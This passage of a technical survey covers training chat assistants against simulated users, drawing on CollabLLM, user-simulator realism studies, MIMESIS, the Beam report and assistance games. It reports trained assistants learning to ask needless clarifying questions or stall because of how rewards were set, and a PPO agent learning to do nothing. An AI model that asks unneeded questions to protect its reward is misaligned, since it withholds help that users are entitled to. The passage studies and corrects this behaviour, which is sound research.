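The same practice with people would be expensive. In one study described below, participants earned $10 for a conversation that took 28 minutes on average. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would cost $1 million and take about 47,000 hours. Simulation replaces paid participants with computation. Suh and colleagues' assistant had 3 billion weights, the simulator had 14 billion, and the two judges had 56 billion in total. Simulating and judging the user therefore probably took more computation than writing the assistant's replies.

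### Rewarding a reply for its later effects

In the basic loop, every reply in a conversation gets the same credit, whether it was a useful question or a careless answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead estimated a separate reward for each reply by simulating what might follow it:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the reply, *f* is a possible continuation and *g* is the hidden goal. *R*, the score for the whole conversation, is the user's success at the task plus a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for how much the user had to read and write.

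In one example, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply asks which method to use and how to handle errors. A judge that scores only the immediate reply rates the code higher. A test of the code gives both replies zero, because the first reply's program is wrong and the second reply doesn't contain one. But the question leads to a correct program within two more turns, so the look-ahead reward is much higher for asking.

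Simulating future turns multiplies the computation. If the program compares eight possible replies and simulates three two-turn continuations of each, it has to generate 48 more assistant replies and 48 more user messages to score a single turn. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two turns gave a good balance between computation and results.

They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user.

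| Assistant | Documents: similarity to the target | Programming: tests passed | Maths: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Untrained, with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained with look-ahead rewards | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The reported average improvement of 18.5 per cent is relative to the prompted model, and corresponds to 1.8 to 4 points in the table. On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained models on rewards for the immediate reply alone, and these did worse than the models trained on look-ahead rewards.

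They then asked 201 people to write a document with one of the three assistants. Users of the trained assistant were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than users of the untrained one and spent 10.4 per cent less time. The prompted assistant often repeated its questions, and its users took the longest. Nobody in this study used a model trained on immediate rewards, so the results don't show how much of the training's benefit came from looking ahead.

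The trained assistant also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28 per cent of clear questions, up from 10 per cent before training, and on 53 per cent of ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent.

### Whether the gains carry over to people

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters by training assistants that differed only in the simulator they practised with. One simulator was a language model prompted to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat.

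The assistants were also tested on people. 283 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements. Each participant took at least five turns, and at every turn chose between replies from two assistants.

| Assistant's practice partner | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the WildChat simulator | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
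| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| WildChat simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points but had no detectable effect on people's preference (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9 per cent). For the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator, the interval was 54.3 to 61.8 per cent.

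More realistic role-playing helped somewhat. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55 per cent of the time. This rose to 61 per cent when each simulated conversation began with a real user's message and the simulator also had a personality, such as impatience. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 68 per cent of the time. Enlarging that simulator from 14 billion to 32 billion weights raised this to 75 per cent, while larger role-playing models brought no significant gain. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and made no significant difference in maths or programming.

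These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM's, because its simulated user was also a role-playing model, GPT-4o-mini. But Wu and colleagues told the model to imitate the user's earlier style and typical user behaviour, trained a larger assistant, and rewarded responses for their later effects. Any of these differences might explain why their assistant helped people.

The WildChat simulator still depends on human data, since it was trained on a large share of the WildChat conversations. But those users were getting help from ChatGPT, and nobody had to label their messages. Like a reward model trained on preference labels, the simulator turns a fixed amount of human data into as much practice as the developer has compute to run.

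### How simulators differ from people

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor point out that a person is harder to simulate than a computer. A programming environment can run the same software as the user's machine, but a simulated user's messages are a guess at what the real user would say.

Language models are poor at simulating users, partly because they are trained to be good assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks for the answer. A person who needed help couldn't give the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the role of the user in only 39 per cent of these tests, compared with 80 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the right point.

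Naous and colleagues trained a user simulator, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The model learned to predict the user's next message, rather than the assistant's, from a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. UserLM-8b stayed in role in 94 per cent of the tests. On a set of maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent as the assistant when GPT-4o also simulated the user, but 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did.

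The fall doesn't prove that the new simulator was more realistic, since no real users attempted the same tasks. UserLM-8b often added its own requirements, such as telling the assistant to name a function "rabbit" or avoid certain built-in functions. Real users do this too, but a simulator could also make tasks harder in ways that people wouldn't.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users directly with real people. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 31 simulators played customers in the same tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

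Most general-purpose simulators made the assistant's job too easy. People wrote short messages 29 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers immediately, and to try another approach when people would have complained. A prompt based on these findings made one simulator more like people in some ways, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

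By contrast, agents succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and three other specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also reports that simulators trained on real conversations sound natural but follow their assigned goals very poorly.

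The final score can be wrong even if the simulated user is realistic. τ-bench uses a program to check whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. Of the conversations that failed this check, people considered 71 per cent successful. Of those that passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arose because the agent had correctly refused a request that broke company policy. These people were playing assigned roles, so the study can't show how they would have behaved with their own money or travel plans.

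### Simulators built for training

Newer simulators are designed to combine natural behaviour with control over the simulated user's goal. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion weights scored 93.2 for its reactions on Zhou and colleagues' measure, compared with 93.5 for people. Some of the strongest general assistants were among the worst at simulating users.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, went on to train agents with such a simulator. They trained the simulator, which has 9 billion weights, first on human conversations and then on a collection in which users explained why they had sent each message and how they felt about the replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for showing 13 difficult behaviours at appropriate moments, including changing its requirements and refusing to clarify a request.

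The researchers trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both in eight environments with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points to the other agent's 26.1.

They also used the simulator's hidden thoughts to give more detailed feedback. After each conversation, another model read the simulator's thoughts and next message and wrote a short note on how the agent could have replied better. As in the method that learns from users' follow-up messages, the agent recomputed the probability of each token in its original reply with this note in its prompt. Training then put more weight on the tokens that the note had made more likely, which raised the average to 31.1.

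No people tested these agents. Phan and colleagues do compare simulators with people on τ-bench, and report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and 82 to 84 per cent with leading models playing the user. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 per cent with people using an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the difference may come from the better agent and not from easier users.

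### A habit of asking questions

A realistic simulator can still teach a bad habit if its tasks make one behaviour unusually rewarding. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case. Beam, an open model with 501 billion weights, was trained partly on tasks in which it operated software tools for a user. In 59 per cent of these tasks it also talked with a simulated user, for about 13 turns on average. Some of these users withheld information until the model asked for it.

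After this training, Beam also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI doesn't identify the cause, but the reward may explain it. The model earned full reward for meeting every requirement and nothing otherwise, so asking an extra question probably reduced the reward little compared with missing a detail. Composer similarly learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits because its reward favoured asking too strongly.

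Reflection AI added two graders to the reward for ordinary conversations. One penalised unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, for example by asking for clarification when the model should have answered. Each grader produced a factor that multiplied the original reward, so a factor of 0.5 would cut a reward of 0.8 to 0.4. The size of each penalty depended on how often that grader's objections had matched human labels.

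The graders reduced the number of questions, though the report doesn't give figures. Reflection AI added the graders only to the reward for ordinary conversations, so the model could still earn rewards for asking questions in tasks where it needed the information.

### Planning to learn the user's goal

A more general solution is to have the assistant decide when a question is worth asking. An assistance game models this problem mathematically. The user and the assistant are two players who share a reward, but only the user knows the goal that determines it. The assistant estimates the goal from the user's actions and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward, given its uncertainty about the goal.

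Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that someone wants quick dinners and a 40 per cent chance that they want cheap ones. The right plan is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts *c* for the user's time and patience. Choosing the likelier plan immediately scores 0.6 on average, while asking first scores 1 − *c*, so asking is better if *c* is below 0.4. If a clearer request makes quick dinners 95 per cent likely, asking is better only if *c* is below 0.05.

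*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The user has a plan for a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct change to a block adds 1 point, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

The standard method, PPO, mostly learned to do nothing, because an assistant that doesn't yet understand the user's plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place. Even with adjustments to the reward and training, its assistant built only 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict both the plan and the user's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible futures before choosing an action. With the same simulated user, its assistant built 27 per cent of the house and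 reduced the user's building actions from 200 to 158.

This planning requires a model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight ways of simulating them. After three minutes, real people had built 25 per cent of a house. A simulator trained only to maximise the reward had built 79 per cent, and one that imitated the recordings had built 9 per cent, probably because its small mistakes accumulated. The best approach combined imitation with planning and reached 26 per cent.

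An assistant trained with this last simulator also helped real players, who needed significantly fewer building actions than when they played alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by SFT and 4.0 for an expert human. So 18 recorded sessions and a great deal of simulated practice were enough to produce a useful assistant.

Conversation is harder to simulate this way. The Minecraft simulator could plan because a simple formula measures progress towards a house, but no such formula measures how good a week of dinners is. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using one language model as the user and another as the judge, much as in the training loop above. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language models that decide when to ask clarifying questions. In its test, the assistant's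 model of the user differs from the simulator, because an assistant wouldn't have a perfect model of real people either.

### When a simulator is good enough

How closely a simulator resembles people in one setting doesn't show how useful it is for training in another. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' overall measure of similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2. But Suh and colleagues used a very similar training method for their WildChat simulator, and training with it produced a better assistant than role-playing did. These results are compatible because the first concerns customer service and the second concerns writing.

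The most direct evidence comes from training assistants that differ only in the user simulator they were trained with and having people compare them, as Suh and colleagues did. This requires few people compared with training on live conversations. At the usual 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, about 300 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish a 58 per cent preference from an even split. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 for each pair of assistants, though these were not all independent because each participant contributed several.

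Tests with unfamiliar simulators can eliminate weak candidates before the developer pays for a human study. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, these tests showed that the assistant trained on role-playing was weak, and tests with people later confirmed it. But several simulators may share the same faults, such as excessive patience. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents' ranking changes, the simulator isn't reliable enough to choose between them. The human conversations used for this check should be separate from those used to build the simulator.

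A simulator that passes once may not remain reliable. As training changes the assistant, the simulator has to predict how people would react to replies unlike any in its training data. Suh and colleagues suggest either retraining the simulator repeatedly or starting simulated conversations partway through real ones, so that it has to predict only a few turns. A convincing test would check whether gains with the simulator still carry over to people after several rounds of training. None of the experiments described here has done this.
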